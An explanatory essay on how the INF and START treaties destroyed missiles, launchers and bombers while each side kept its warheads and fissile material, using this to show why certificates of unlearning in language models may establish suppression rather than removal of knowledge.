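# Destroying nuclear delivery vehicles while keeping the warheads, and what this implies for certifying unlearning

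## What are delivery vehicles, warheads and fissile material, and what is an unlearning certificate?

Between 1987 and 2010, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed a series of treaties to reduce their nuclear forces. To comply, the two countries destroyed thousands of missiles, launchers and bombers, often while the other side's inspectors watched. None of the treaties required either country to destroy its warheads or give up the plutonium and uranium inside them. Both countries removed the warheads, kept them, and remained free to use them again.

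Machine learning has a similar gap. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, get requests to make a model forget something, such as a person's private data, a copyrighted book, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Researchers call this unlearning. Developers can often stop a model from showing the knowledge, but removing it is much harder, and a claim that a model has "unlearned" something may refer to either.

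### Three layers of a nuclear force

The most basic component is fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a weapon needs, and raising that share takes an industrial plant with long chains of centrifuges. To make plutonium, operators have to irradiate uranium in a reactor, dissolve the spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, behind heavy shielding because the fuel is so radioactive. Both processes are slow and expensive, but the material lasts. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons plutonium, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and uranium-235 decays far more slowly.

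The warhead is the nuclear explosive device. To make one, a state shapes fissile material into precise components and joins them with high explosive, electrical parts and mechanical parts. In the United States, final assembly takes place at the Pantex plant in Amarillo, Texas. The US National Academies' *Nuclear Weapons* (2005) describes what happens next. The military stores the warhead, mounts it on a missile or loads it onto an aircraft, and removes it from time to time for maintenance. The warhead may also sit in storage for years as a spare, a source of parts, or a reserve for enlarging the deployed force. To scrap a warhead, workers take it apart and store the nuclear components for reuse or final disposal.

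A delivery vehicle is the missile or bomber that carries the warhead to its target. A missile also needs a launcher, which may be a silo, a heavy truck or a submarine tube. On a ballistic missile, each warhead travels inside a re-entry vehicle, a shell that protects it from the heat of re-entering the atmosphere. Some missiles carry several, each aimed at a different target. Building these systems takes an aerospace industry, large assembly plants and a programme of test flights. The warhead is a separate object, so technicians can remove it from one missile and, after some adaptation, mount it on another.

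Delivery vehicles are the easiest part of a nuclear arsenal to observe by satellite. Silos, submarines in port and bombers on an airfield all show up in photographs, and other countries can record the radio signals a missile sends out during a test flight. But a photograph of a silo doesn't show how many warheads are on the missile inside. Warheads in storage are even harder to track because they are much smaller than the vehicles that carry them, as noted in *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023) by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. When the National Academies looked at the matter, the uncertainty in official American estimates of the Russian stockpile could be as large as "plus or minus 5,000" warheads, and the whole world probably had about 30,000.

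A satellite has a fair chance of finding the enrichment plants and reactors that produce fissile material, because they are large industrial sites. The metal itself is harder to find because it fits in containers on a shelf indoors.

### The treaties from 1987 to 2026

Five treaties matter here. "Strategic", in their names and terms, refers roughly to weapons of intercontinental range.

- INF Treaty, signed 1987: a ban on all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, in force from 1 June 1988 until the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, according to NTI's *INF Treaty* (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group).
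- START I, signed 1991: a limit for each side of 6,000 counted warheads on 1,600 strategic missiles and bombers, in force from December 1994 to December 2009. The figures are those in the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of treaties for the US Congress.
- START II, signed 1993: a cut to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and a ban on land-based strategic missiles with more than one warhead. It never entered into force.
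- Moscow Treaty, signed 2002: a ceiling of 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, which applied on one date, 31 December 2012.
- New START, signed 2010: a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) records.

Where these treaties limited warheads, they limited only deployed ones, not those in storage. START I counted deployed warheads indirectly, treating each missile or bomber as carrying the number the treaty attributed to its type. Some bomber weapons did not count at all, so the Congressional Research Service estimated that a country could deploy 8,000 or 9,000 weapons and stay within the limit of 6,000.

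Nothing has replaced New START. On the day it expired, President Trump wrote that the United States should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one. Russian officials answered six days later that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

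### How one country checks another

Verification is the process by which one country judges whether another is keeping to an agreement. It usually begins with a declaration, in which each side lists the items the treaty limits, with their numbers and locations. Each side later sends a notification when it moves or destroys an item. Under the INF Treaty and START I, these first lists set the baseline for all later reductions.

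Each country then compares the list with what it can observe through national technical means, which are its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) explains that these systems work from outside the other country's territory, and that the two powers would run them even without a treaty because they supply military intelligence. A treaty adds a promise not to interfere with these systems or hide things from them. The American and Soviet agreements of 1972 already contained that promise.

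On-site inspection, by contrast, happens only where a treaty grants the right to it. The INF Treaty was the first to grant it on a large scale on American and Soviet soil. NTI lists five kinds of inspection:

- baseline visits to check the declared numbers
- elimination inspections to confirm the destruction of missiles and launchers
- closeout inspections to confirm that activity at a site had ended
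- short-notice visits, up to 20 a year at first and 10 a year towards the end
- a permanent watch outside one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah

New START kept a simpler version of this system. In its first eleven months, the two sides exchanged more than 1,700 notifications, American teams made 16 inspections, and Russian teams made 17.

The Congressional Research Service states that no treaty is "100% verifiable". In the 1970s, American officials wanted high confidence that they would detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. The Reagan administration wanted to detect lesser violations too, though the two standards sounded much alike in Senate testimony. Under either standard, analysts give political leaders incomplete evidence, and the leaders decide whether it amounts to compliance.

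A treaty can also set a limit that inspectors cannot check. The Moscow Treaty limited deployed strategic warheads without an agreed definition of which warheads counted. Each government declared a number using its own counting method, and the other could not confirm it. The Bush administration had argued that the treaty needed no new monitoring because the START I arrangements were still in force. Those arrangements produced plenty of data about missiles and bombers, but without a shared definition, no one could tell from the data whether either side was over the limit.

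### Weights, unlearning and certificates

Unlearning also lacks an agreed definition. A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training spreads a document's effect across many of these numbers, so a developer cannot delete a fact the way one deletes a file. In its common, broad sense, unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge or the influence of certain training data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object to that breadth and would keep the word for cases where the developer names an exact set of training data and the changed model is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one trained from scratch without it. Retraining from scratch would meet this standard, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes it as prohibitively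 expensive for models with billions or trillions of weights. Developers therefore modify the finished model, and how deep the modification goes is an open question.

Yoon and colleagues use "Paris is the capital of France" as an example of something a developer might want a model to forget. Suppose that after the developer changes the model, it replies "I don't know" when a user asks for the capital of France, but still answers correctly when asked which capital city the Eiffel Tower stands in, or when asked the original question in Portuguese. The developer has achieved suppression, which means the change blocks the output on some access routes (ways of getting the model to show what it knows) but the knowledge stays in the weights. Removal would mean that the fact is gone from the weights, so no wording brings it back, though the model could learn it again. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*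 (2026) puts a middle level between the two, where the knowledge is weaker but still present, and counts true forgetting in large models as an unsolved problem. It also warns that a model that never gives the answer in tests may still contain it.

An unlearning certificate is a statement by a developer or auditor that a model has undergone unlearning, meant for a regulator, court or customer to rely on. The evidence may come from the model's replies to test questions or from examining its weights. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, found no standard framework for such checks and cite a case in which a model can pass by one criterion and fail by another. A product built on a model may also draw on outside documents or stored memory, and developers keep updating it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, conclude that testing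 the model alone is not enough to establish removal in such products.

A certificate can be true but narrow. An auditor might correctly report that a model did not name Paris in answer to any of a thousand test questions, even though the fact remained in the weights and the developer still had the training data and a copy of the original model. In 1990 an inspector could also correctly report that a Soviet missile no longer existed, even though its warhead was in storage. What does an accurate certificate establish if it covers one layer and the owner keeps the layers beneath it?

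## What did the INF and START treaties destroy, and what could each side keep?

The elimination protocols of the INF Treaty and START I specified how the owner had to destroy each missile, launcher or bomber and what the other side could watch. Under both treaties the owner kept the nuclear device. The other parts it kept varied, and under one START I procedure it kept the entire missile.

### One SS-20, from notice to signature

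The SS-20 was a Soviet truck-mounted missile with three warheads, each in its own re-entry vehicle. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency, describes how the destruction of an SS-20 began. The Soviet Union gave 30 days' notice of the place and estimated date. The American team gave 72 hours' notice and then travelled under escort to the site, which for most SS-20s was Kapustin Yar, a missile test range in the south of the country.

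Under Section II, paragraph 3 of the INF Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (the Federation of American Scientists keeps a copy), a missile's "nuclear warhead device and guidance elements may be removed" before it arrives at the elimination facility. The owner could choose whether to remove them, and the paragraph does not require anyone to report where they went.

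On site, the inspectors compared the missiles with those listed in the notification. Immediately before the destruction, they confirmed and recorded the missiles' type and number. If they thought it necessary, they could also look inside the launch canister, the closed tube that held the missile.

The Soviet crew could then either blow up the missile inside its canister or burn its stages, the rocket sections that fire one after another in flight. Before a stage was burned, an inspector had to check that it carried no data-collecting instruments, and then had to keep it in sight until the fire was out. The protocol gives no reason for the instrument check, but burning a rocket motor with sensors attached would also test it. Afterwards the crew burned, crushed or blew up any remaining fuel, nozzles and motor casings.

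The crew also had to crush or flatten the front section, "including reentry vehicles, minus nuclear warhead devices", and the instrument compartment, minus its guidance elements. So the crew destroyed the three re-entry vehicles, but without the nuclear warheads inside.

The American Pershing II, which carried a single warhead, went through nearly the same steps. American crews fired the rocket motors in test stands, while Soviet crews mostly used explosives. Both sides had to crush or flatten the front section, excluding the nuclear device and guidance elements.

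Most of the protocol's detail concerns the vehicle, and the aim was to "preclude the possibility of restoration". To destroy an SS-20 launcher, a crew had to cut the lifting mechanism in two at places that were not assembly joints, presumably because mechanics can put a joint back together. The crew also had to cut at least 0.78 metres off the chassis behind the rear axle. The protocol had no equivalent requirements for the nuclear device, because it was not on the list of things to destroy.

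### What the two sides signed

Two documents came out of each elimination. In the first, a representative of the owner and the leader of the visiting team confirmed in writing that the crew had completed the procedures, and for how many items of which type. The second was the inspection report, whose contents appear in the full treaty text that NTI hosts. The team leader had to hand it over within two hours of the end of the inspection, in English and Russian. It had to be "factual", and it had to contain:

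- the type of inspection and the site
- the number of missiles, stages, launchers and pieces of support equipment that the inspectors had observed
- any measurements they had recorded
- any photographs, as attachments

The team leader and one of the escorts signed it, each country kept a copy, and the inspected side could add written comments.

For a single SS-20, the signatures established that a Soviet crew had put one missile of a declared type through the agreed steps at Kapustin Yar, but they established nothing about the warheads.

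The inspection protocol allowed inspectors scales, measuring devices and radiation detectors, which can pick up nuclear material. It specified that the detectors were for checking closed canisters that the owner declared to hold a missile outside the treaty. During visits to missile bases, inspectors could examine a treaty missile only from the outside, by looking and measuring.

These reports were very literal. Harahan describes an inspection at an air base in Arizona where the Soviet team found American cruise missile canisters about 20 inches shorter than those in the official photographs, and training missiles that didn't all match. American officers explained that the missiles were for different kinds of training. The Soviet team made no accusation and wrote in its report that the training missiles differed in configuration.

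Public language was looser. At the signing in 1987, President Reagan spoke of eliminating an "entire class of United States and Soviet nuclear missiles". In Arizona in May 1991, General Vladimir Medvedev, who headed the Soviet centre responsible for the inspections, said the two countries had eliminated an entire class of nuclear weapons. People often use "weapon" for the missile, so he may have meant the same thing, but the documents the inspectors signed refer to missiles, as Reagan did.

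By the INF Treaty's deadline, the United States had eliminated 846 missiles: 234 Pershing IIs, 169 older, shorter-range Pershing IAs, and 443 ground-launched cruise missiles. The Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846, including 654 SS-20s and 957 shorter-range SS-12s and SS-23s. It destroyed 72 of the SS-20s by launching them from two bases in the east, a method the treaty allowed for up to 100 missiles in the first six months. American inspectors watched every launch. Over three years, the United States sent 129 teams to Soviet eliminations.

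The Soviet Union destroyed its last two SS-20s on 12 May 1991. A crew crushed two front sections, including the re-entry vehicles, then detonated the missiles in front of inspectors and journalists. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, notes that both countries could adapt the warheads from all the missiles destroyed under the treaty for systems it did not cover.

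### START I had a rule for each kind of item

START I covered a wider range of hardware, and its negotiators wrote a separate procedure for each kind. The table is based on the US State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1996) and, for bombers, on FAS's copy of the same text.

| Item | What the owner had to do | How the other side checked | When the item stopped counting |
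|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile land-based missile | Take off the re-entry vehicles; burn or blow up any stages that still held fuel; crush, cut or blow up the casings and the front section | Inspectors on site, before and during the work | After the last step |
| Silo | Move the missile at least 1,000 metres away; dig the silo out to 8 metres or blast it to 6 | Satellites, during the work and for 90 days after | After the digging or blasting |
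| Submarine launch tube | Take out the missiles; remove the whole missile section, or cut out the tubes and the hull around them | Satellites | Once all the hatches and the fairings around them were off |
| Heavy bomber | Cut off the tail; detach the wings; cut the fuselage in two where the wings had joined it | Satellites, with a right to inspect | Once the tail was off |

The aim was again to stop anyone restoring the vehicle. A crew had to sever a bomber's tail at a place "obviously not an assembly joint". A submarine could go back to sea in another role only if it had no vertical tubes wide enough for its country's smallest submarine-launched ballistic missile. It also had to look different enough from a missile submarine for a satellite to tell them apart.

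Of the START I rules, the one for mobile missiles is closest to the INF procedure, but it treats re-entry vehicles differently. Under the INF Treaty, the owner could remove the nuclear device but had to crush the empty re-entry vehicle. Under START I, the owner had to remove the re-entry vehicles before inspectors examined the missile, and the list of parts to destroy leaves them out. The list does include the platform that held them and the mechanism that released them in flight. The owner of a START I mobile missile therefore kept the shell as well as the warhead inside it, and could put them on another compatible missile.

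After watching a crew eliminate a missile, the inspection team's leader and an escort had to confirm in a factual written report "that the inspection team has completed its inspection". Their report covered only what the team had observed. Under the treaty itself, the missile no longer counted once the crew had finished the procedures.

Of the elimination procedures, the one for silos left the most intact. The owner had only to move the missile a kilometre away from the silo before destroying the silo, and the other side verified the destruction by satellite. A silo-based missile could not be launched without its silo, so the reduction was real, but the owner could keep the missile and its warheads.

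### The dispute over the first stage of the MX

The rules for silos and mobile missiles differed so much that a missile's classification mattered. The United States kept the MX (Peacekeeper), a land-based missile with several warheads, in silos. But START I classed it as mobile, so the United States had to destroy the missile as well as the silo. The two countries then disagreed about how much of the missile had to be destroyed.

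The United States held that it had to destroy only the first stage, according to *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, an undated text written after March 1997 by the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. On its reading, the United States could keep the other two stages, the guidance system and the "bus" (the mechanism that releases the re-entry vehicles). Russian experts called this "a direct breach of the Treaty", according to the same text.

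The factory that had made the first stage of the MX was now making the Castor-120, a commercial rocket that the Russian side regarded as equivalent to it. If so, the United States was destroying the only part of the missile it could still replace and keeping the rest. The centre also feared this would let the United States get around the START II ban on land-based missiles with several warheads.

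The treaty's text supports both readings. Article III, in the US State Department's *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, says the first stage "shall be considered to be" the missile if a country stores and transports the missile in stages. By that definition, a country that destroys the first stage has destroyed the missile. But the elimination protocol requires the crew to deal with "stages", in the plural, and names the front section and the releasing mechanism separately.

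The Russian reading looks stronger on the text alone, because the clause in Article III covers what to count, while the protocol covers what to destroy. But the centre reports the American position second-hand and cites no clause to support it. The two governments could also adjust procedures in a joint commission, so the published text may not show the final procedures.

An American official could have reported in good faith that an MX missile had been eliminated, and a Russian official looking at the same wreckage could have denied it, because the two countries disagreed about how much of the missile had to be destroyed. They disagreed even though both had measured and photographed the missile and entered it in a shared database.

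### Counting warheads without looking at them

START I and New START also limited the number of warheads, so each side needed a total it could justify, but neither treaty's total came from examining warheads. The INF Treaty had already used a simple version of this approach, in which each missile counted as a set number of warheads. Near the end of the elimination period, neither side could have more intermediate-range launchers deployed than it needed for missiles counted as carrying 171 warheads. For the Soviet Union that meant at most 57 SS-20s, since each counted as three warheads.

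START I applied the same idea to the whole strategic force. The parties counted launchers, assumed that each one held a missile, and multiplied by the number of warheads they had agreed to count for that type of missile. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains that, in most cases, this was the largest number of re-entry vehicles in any test flight of that type.

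The negotiators based the rules for new missiles on test flights because the other side could observe them from a distance. They also ruled out some obvious tricks. If a missile went through the motions of releasing a re-entry vehicle during a test without releasing one, it still counted as a release. Another trick could have been to test a large new missile with only one or two re-entry vehicles to get a low warhead count.

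To prevent that, a formula set a minimum warhead count for most new types. The minimum was 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight (roughly, the payload it can lift) divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. For an imaginary missile that lifts 2,000 kilograms and uses re-entry vehicles of 190 kilograms, 40 percent of the throw-weight is 800 kilograms, and 800 divided by 190 is about 4.2. The missile would therefore count as carrying at least four warheads, even if it had only ever flown with one.

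The result could be too high or too low. Bombers counted as far fewer warheads than they could carry. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although it could carry up to 20 of the missiles. A bomber without them counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles.

Under START I, on the other hand, an empty silo still counted as a missile with its full set of warheads until the silo was destroyed. The United States had removed the missiles from 100 silos by 2008 but had not destroyed the silos, so all 100 still counted. New START later allowed a cheaper method, filling the silo with earth or gravel. A country could also devise its own method. It might have to demonstrate that method to the other side, but the other side had no right to refuse it.

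New START replaced the agreed numbers with a count of the re-entry vehicles on each deployed missile. Each country declared its total and updated it every six months. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base where the other side kept deployed missiles or bombers. Their hosts first gave them a list of how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts had to show that its figure was correct.

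This was a spot check, so the chance of catching a cheating country depended on how many missiles it had overloaded. If it had overloaded one missile in ten, inspectors who checked ten at random in a year would have had about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile. If it had overloaded one in a hundred, the chance would have been about 10 percent. A few extra warheads would therefore probably have gone unnoticed, but they would not have mattered much against a limit of 1,550.

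Bombers were again an exception. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers day to day, so an inspector would have found none to count. The negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, a figure the Congressional Research Service calls arbitrary.

Inspectors counted re-entry vehicles. START I counted each one as one warhead, whatever was inside it. According to the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, the negotiators discussed this at length and deliberately chose the word "warhead" over "nuclear warhead". Under New START, a conventional warhead on a ballistic missile counted towards the nuclear limit. The rule made counting easier because nobody had to establish that an object was nuclear.

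### What the counts missed in storage

The two methods treated stored warheads differently. Suppose a country has 100 missiles of a type it has tested with eight re-entry vehicles. It loads four warheads on each missile and keeps another 400 in a depot. This force would count as 800 warheads under START I and 400 under New START.

The New START figure accurately counts the warheads on the missiles but omits the 400 in the depot. The START I figure overstates the load because it also counts the empty places on the missiles. If the owner moved the 400 warheads from the depot to the missiles, the New START total would double, but the START I total would not change. START I's cruder method covered more only in the limited sense that it already counted the places those warheads would fill.

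START I also let each country lower the number of warheads counted for each missile of some types by removing re-entry vehicles, up to 1,250 in all. For the Minuteman III, the United States then had to destroy and replace the platform that had held them. For other types, a country had to do this only if it had lowered the number by more than two. The treaty never required either country to destroy the re-entry vehicles it removed. If the depot in the example had held 4,000 warheads instead of 400, neither treaty's total would have changed.

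START I gave inspectors little access to stored warheads. Under the US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, they could make ten visits a year to look at re-entry vehicles, normally on one deployed missile each time. At bases for rail-mobile missiles, they could inspect the tracks, the entrances and the associated buildings, "except for those structures where reentry vehicles are stored". At some bomber bases they could enter the weapons storage areas, but only to look for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. They could open only containers and vehicles big enough to hold one of these missiles, so they could not check smaller containers for nuclear bombs.

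In April 2009, Presidents Obama and Medvedev announced that the New START talks would cover "the reduction and limitation of strategic offensive arms". The Congressional Research Service interprets that wording as a sign that stored warheads had been excluded from the talks before the negotiators met.

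## Why were warheads and fissile material left out?

The United States wanted to keep its warheads, and the Reagan administration said so in public. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearings on the INF Treaty, which opened on 25 January 1988, the committee's senior Republican, Jesse Helms of North Carolina, complained that the treaty spared "the part of the nuclear weapon that kills people and destroys property". According to Time magazine, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and the negotiators Max Kampelman and Maynard Glitman answered that the United States had insisted on keeping the warheads to guard against a shortage of fissionable material and to keep sensitive technology from Soviet inspectors.

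The State Department had also given its reasons in a written analysis, which President Reagan sent to the Senate that day as part of the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988). The department too wanted to conserve the material. It added that destroying warheads would be "meaningless" unless the treaty also banned the manufacture of new ones, and that such a ban would be extremely difficult to verify because warheads are small.

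Helms opposed the treaty and was looking for ways to slow it down. But his complaint was accurate, and supporters of disarmament had already made it. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, was working with Soviet scientists on ways to verify the destruction of warheads. On the day of the signing, he called the absence of warheads from the treaty "a definite omission" in the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit*.

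Helms feared that Soviet technicians would take the explosives out of the SS-20s and mount them on missiles aimed at the United States. Carlucci answered that this would take "some redesign and some testing", according to a Christian Science Monitor report filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). Such work would delay reuse but not prevent it. According to a Congressional Quarterly summary in the same file, even if the warheads didn't fit other missiles, their nuclear fuel could go into new warheads. The United States itself later reused the Pershing II warhead in a bomb.

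### Was fissile material scarce?

Less than a month after the hearings opened, Energy Secretary John Herrington, whose department made the country's plutonium, told Congress, "We're awash in plutonium. We have more than we need." Cochran (1988) quoted him in *Concerning the Draft Environmental Impact Statement on the Special Isotope Separation Facility* and reported that the American stock of weapons plutonium was about 100 tonnes, of which the roughly 520 American warheads affected by the INF Treaty held about 1.8 tonnes, or less than 2 percent. The United States was already recovering nearly 6 tonnes a year from other retired warheads, so the INF warheads would have added about four months' worth.

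Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was fighting a proposed billion-dollar plutonium plant, so he had a motive to stress the surplus. Herrington wanted the plant as an "insurance policy", which gave him a motive to play down the surplus, but he still said there was too much plutonium.

The shortage argument is harder to dismiss for the other materials in a warhead. The United States had produced no new weapons uranium since 1964, so its stock could not grow. Tritium, a radioactive gas that boosts the explosion, was in short supply. Half of it decays in about 12 years, and after the United States stopped making it in 1988, the country relied for years on what it recovered from dismantled weapons. But tritium is not fissionable material, and workers remove its containers early in dismantling a warhead, so a treaty could have required owners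 to destroy warheads and let them keep the gas.

Carlucci also argued that the Soviet Union could produce uranium and other nuclear materials much more easily than the United States, so if both countries gave up material and remained free to make more, the Soviets would recover first. That is sound if production continues, but a verified halt would have removed the problem. The administration had rejected proposals to halt production on both sides, partly on the grounds that the Soviets could outproduce the United States. The Soviets would also have given up more. The Senate committee staff estimated that the treaty took 1,667 Soviet warheads out of front-line service and 429 American ones.

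*Plutonium and International Security* (Gibbons, 1994), by the White House science adviser, described "vast stockpiles" of plutonium and highly enriched uranium as excess to military needs. The Cold War had ended by then, so his statement is a poor guide to what officials should have believed in 1988. Herrington's statement is a better guide, and it largely refutes the shortage argument as it applies to plutonium.

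### Soviet inspectors in American plants

The secrecy argument was stronger. A crew can blow up a missile in front of foreign inspectors and reveal very little. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies in Moscow explains that a warhead has to be taken apart in stages. Workers remove the non-nuclear parts and the tritium, take out the explosive package, separate the high explosive from the nuclear parts, and put the nuclear parts in canisters. Anyone who watched would learn the weight of the fissile material and the size and shape of the pieces, which both countries kept secret. The Center wanted verification to cover warheads, but it still ruled out direct observation.

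*A Breakthrough in Arms Control?* (Farenthold, 1988) reports that Soviet inspectors in east Texas watched the United States destroy its first missiles under the treaty in September 1988, while the warheads were kept elsewhere, at a location the government did not name.

Any inspection right the Americans demanded in the Soviet Union also applied in the United States. Glitman recalled the problem in an oral history published by ADST, which records the memories of American diplomats. His colleagues kept finding loopholes in their own inspection plans and writing stricter rules to close them, only to find more. A White House official called it the "Fruit Loops problem", after the breakfast cereal, because the American proposal had grown so broad that Soviet inspectors could have demanded entry to a Kellogg's factory. The more serious concern was that they could also have demanded entry to weapons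 plants.

Secrecy was a good reason not to let inspectors watch warheads being dismantled, but a weaker reason to leave out the fissile material. In a 1991 report, American and Soviet scientists working through the Federation of American Scientists proposed that each country move an agreed weight of plutonium and uranium from its weapons plants into storage under inspection, which would not have required anyone to look at a warhead. The report is reprinted in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Military Implications of START I and START II* (1992). The United States had also studied the problem of inspecting dismantlement in a large field test in 1967.

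### Small objects, shared plants and metal that lasts

Robert Barker, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons when the INF Treaty was signed, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1992 that some nuclear weapons are about the size of a fire extinguisher. He said that if the Russians made the slightest effort to hide one, inspectors would not have even a slight chance of finding it.

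Inspection was also difficult because both countries generally dismantled warheads in the same factories that built replacements for ageing ones. A warhead might arrive to be scrapped on the same day that another of the same type left for a missile base, so an inspector who counted only arrivals would learn little. Von Hippel thought this problem was manageable. Russia reportedly had four such plants and could use each for either dismantling or assembly, while the United States, which had only Pantex, could dismantle and assemble warheads in separate batches.

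Carlucci raised another practical objection, that destroying fissile material was a "virtual impossibility". He was nearly right in the literal sense, since plutonium is still plutonium after it is crushed or burned. But a country can make the material much harder to use. Von Hippel explained in 1992 that weapons uranium, which is more than 90 percent uranium-235, can be diluted to the few percent used in power stations, and that its owner would then need an enrichment plant to reverse the process. Plutonium is more difficult because even a small group could chemically separate it from diluted fuel. Von Hippel preferred to mix it into glass with highly radioactive waste. Carlucci's objection was therefore stronger for plutonium than for uranium, and it did not apply to dismantling warheads, which leaves the metal intact.

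Negotiators had turned to missiles and bombers long before 1987, for reasons von Hippel also described. In 1956 President Eisenhower proposed that both countries stop making fissile material for weapons and accept inspections. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations added a plan to dismantle large numbers of warheads. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the proposals as an attempt to lock it into a smaller arsenal and as an excuse for spying. The talks then moved to launchers and bombers, which each side could watch with its own satellites. Two decades later, American officials also worried about what foreign inspectors might see.

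### What counted as effective verification

A week after the signing, Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, said in a speech preserved in the CIA file that the United States had to be able to "detect any militarily significant noncompliance in time for us to respond appropriately". This was the administration's standard, and it was close to the one American officials had used in the 1970s. The administration never promised to catch every violation. Admiral William Crowe, the country's top military officer, told senators that the service chiefs found the treaty "adequately verifiable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Opens Drive for Arms Pact Approval*.

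The standard has two parts, the size of the violation and the time available to respond to it. Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles. Only a right to inspect anywhere at any time could offer hope of ruling that out, and the United States did not want to grant Soviet inspectors the same right. But he argued that a hidden missile force would lose its value because the Soviet Union could not test the missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being detected.

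Helms challenged Nitze on the number of SS-20s. The Soviet Union had declared 650, and Helms said that American military intelligence data pointed to as many as 300 more. Nitze answered that a hidden force would become steadily less reliable because the Soviets could not flight-test it (Belcher 1988, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*). Glitman recalled that the negotiators applied similar reasoning to the treaty's 13-year inspection period, which was about how long experts expected the missiles to take to become obsolete.

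The passage of time, which helped inspectors with a hidden SS-20, would have helped them little with a hidden stock of warheads. A country can keep a hidden warhead without flight tests, launch crews or a missile base. It needs a secure building, some maintenance and fresh tritium, none of which is easy to see from space. The plutonium inside will outlast any inspection period.

Barker called it "preposterous" to think that anyone could count warheads "down to a count of one". Nitze had never asked for that precision with missiles, and a single hidden warhead would hardly have mattered between two countries with more than 20,000 each. Barker's stronger objection was his doubt that inspectors could find hidden warheads at all, because it would apply to several hundred as well as to one. Von Hippel conceded that nobody could prove the absence of hidden warheads, but he thought declarations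 and old production records could narrow the uncertainty. That is a weaker assurance than Nitze offered for missiles.

### Could each side simply make more?

Von Hippel and the State Department agreed that destroying warheads achieves little if the owner can replace them. Von Hippel told the Los Angeles Times that destroying them makes no sense "unless you clamp shut the spigot" that supplies new nuclear material. He concluded that the two countries should also stop production, while the State Department concluded that the treaty should leave warheads alone.

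The treaty's design supports his conclusion better. Destroying SS-20s would also have achieved little if the Soviet Union could build more, so the negotiators banned producing and testing the missiles and put American inspectors outside the factory at Votkinsk. They could have tried something similar for plutonium and enriched uranium, since reactors and enrichment plants are much easier to find than warheads. That would have taken a larger negotiation, toward a result the administration did not want.

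Even without a production ban, dismantling warheads would have lengthened the warning before a country could rearm, so "meaningless" was too strong a word. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies accepts that either country could easily assemble new warheads from stored material, but it expects that producing an additional number would take considerable time. The length of the added warning would depend on how many production lines the country kept open.

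### Why destroying missiles cuts the force

There was also a positive case for choosing delivery vehicles. Suppose a country has W warheads and room for S of them on working missiles and bombers. A warhead can't reach its target without a missile or bomber to carry it, so the usable force is the smaller of the two numbers, min(W, S).

An imaginary country has 1,000 warheads and 200 missiles that carry three warheads each. The missiles hold 600 warheads, so 400 are spare. In the lower half of the table, the country also has bombers that can carry 700 warheads and are not covered by the treaty. For simplicity, any warhead fits any missile or bomber.

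| What the country does | Warheads (W) | Places (S) | Usable force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missiles only:** nothing | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Destroys 300 warheads | 700 | 600 | 600 |
| Destroys 100 missiles | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| **Missiles and bombers:** nothing | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| Destroys 300 warheads | 700 | 1,300 | 700 |
| Destroys 100 missiles | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If missiles are the country's only delivery vehicles, destroying 300 warheads would not reduce the number it can deliver, because it would still have enough to fill every missile. It would have to destroy 700 warheads to have the same effect as destroying 100 missiles. If it secretly kept another 200 warheads, it could not deliver them, but 50 hidden missiles would add 150 warheads to its usable force. Where warheads are plentiful, it makes sense for inspectors to concentrate on the missiles.

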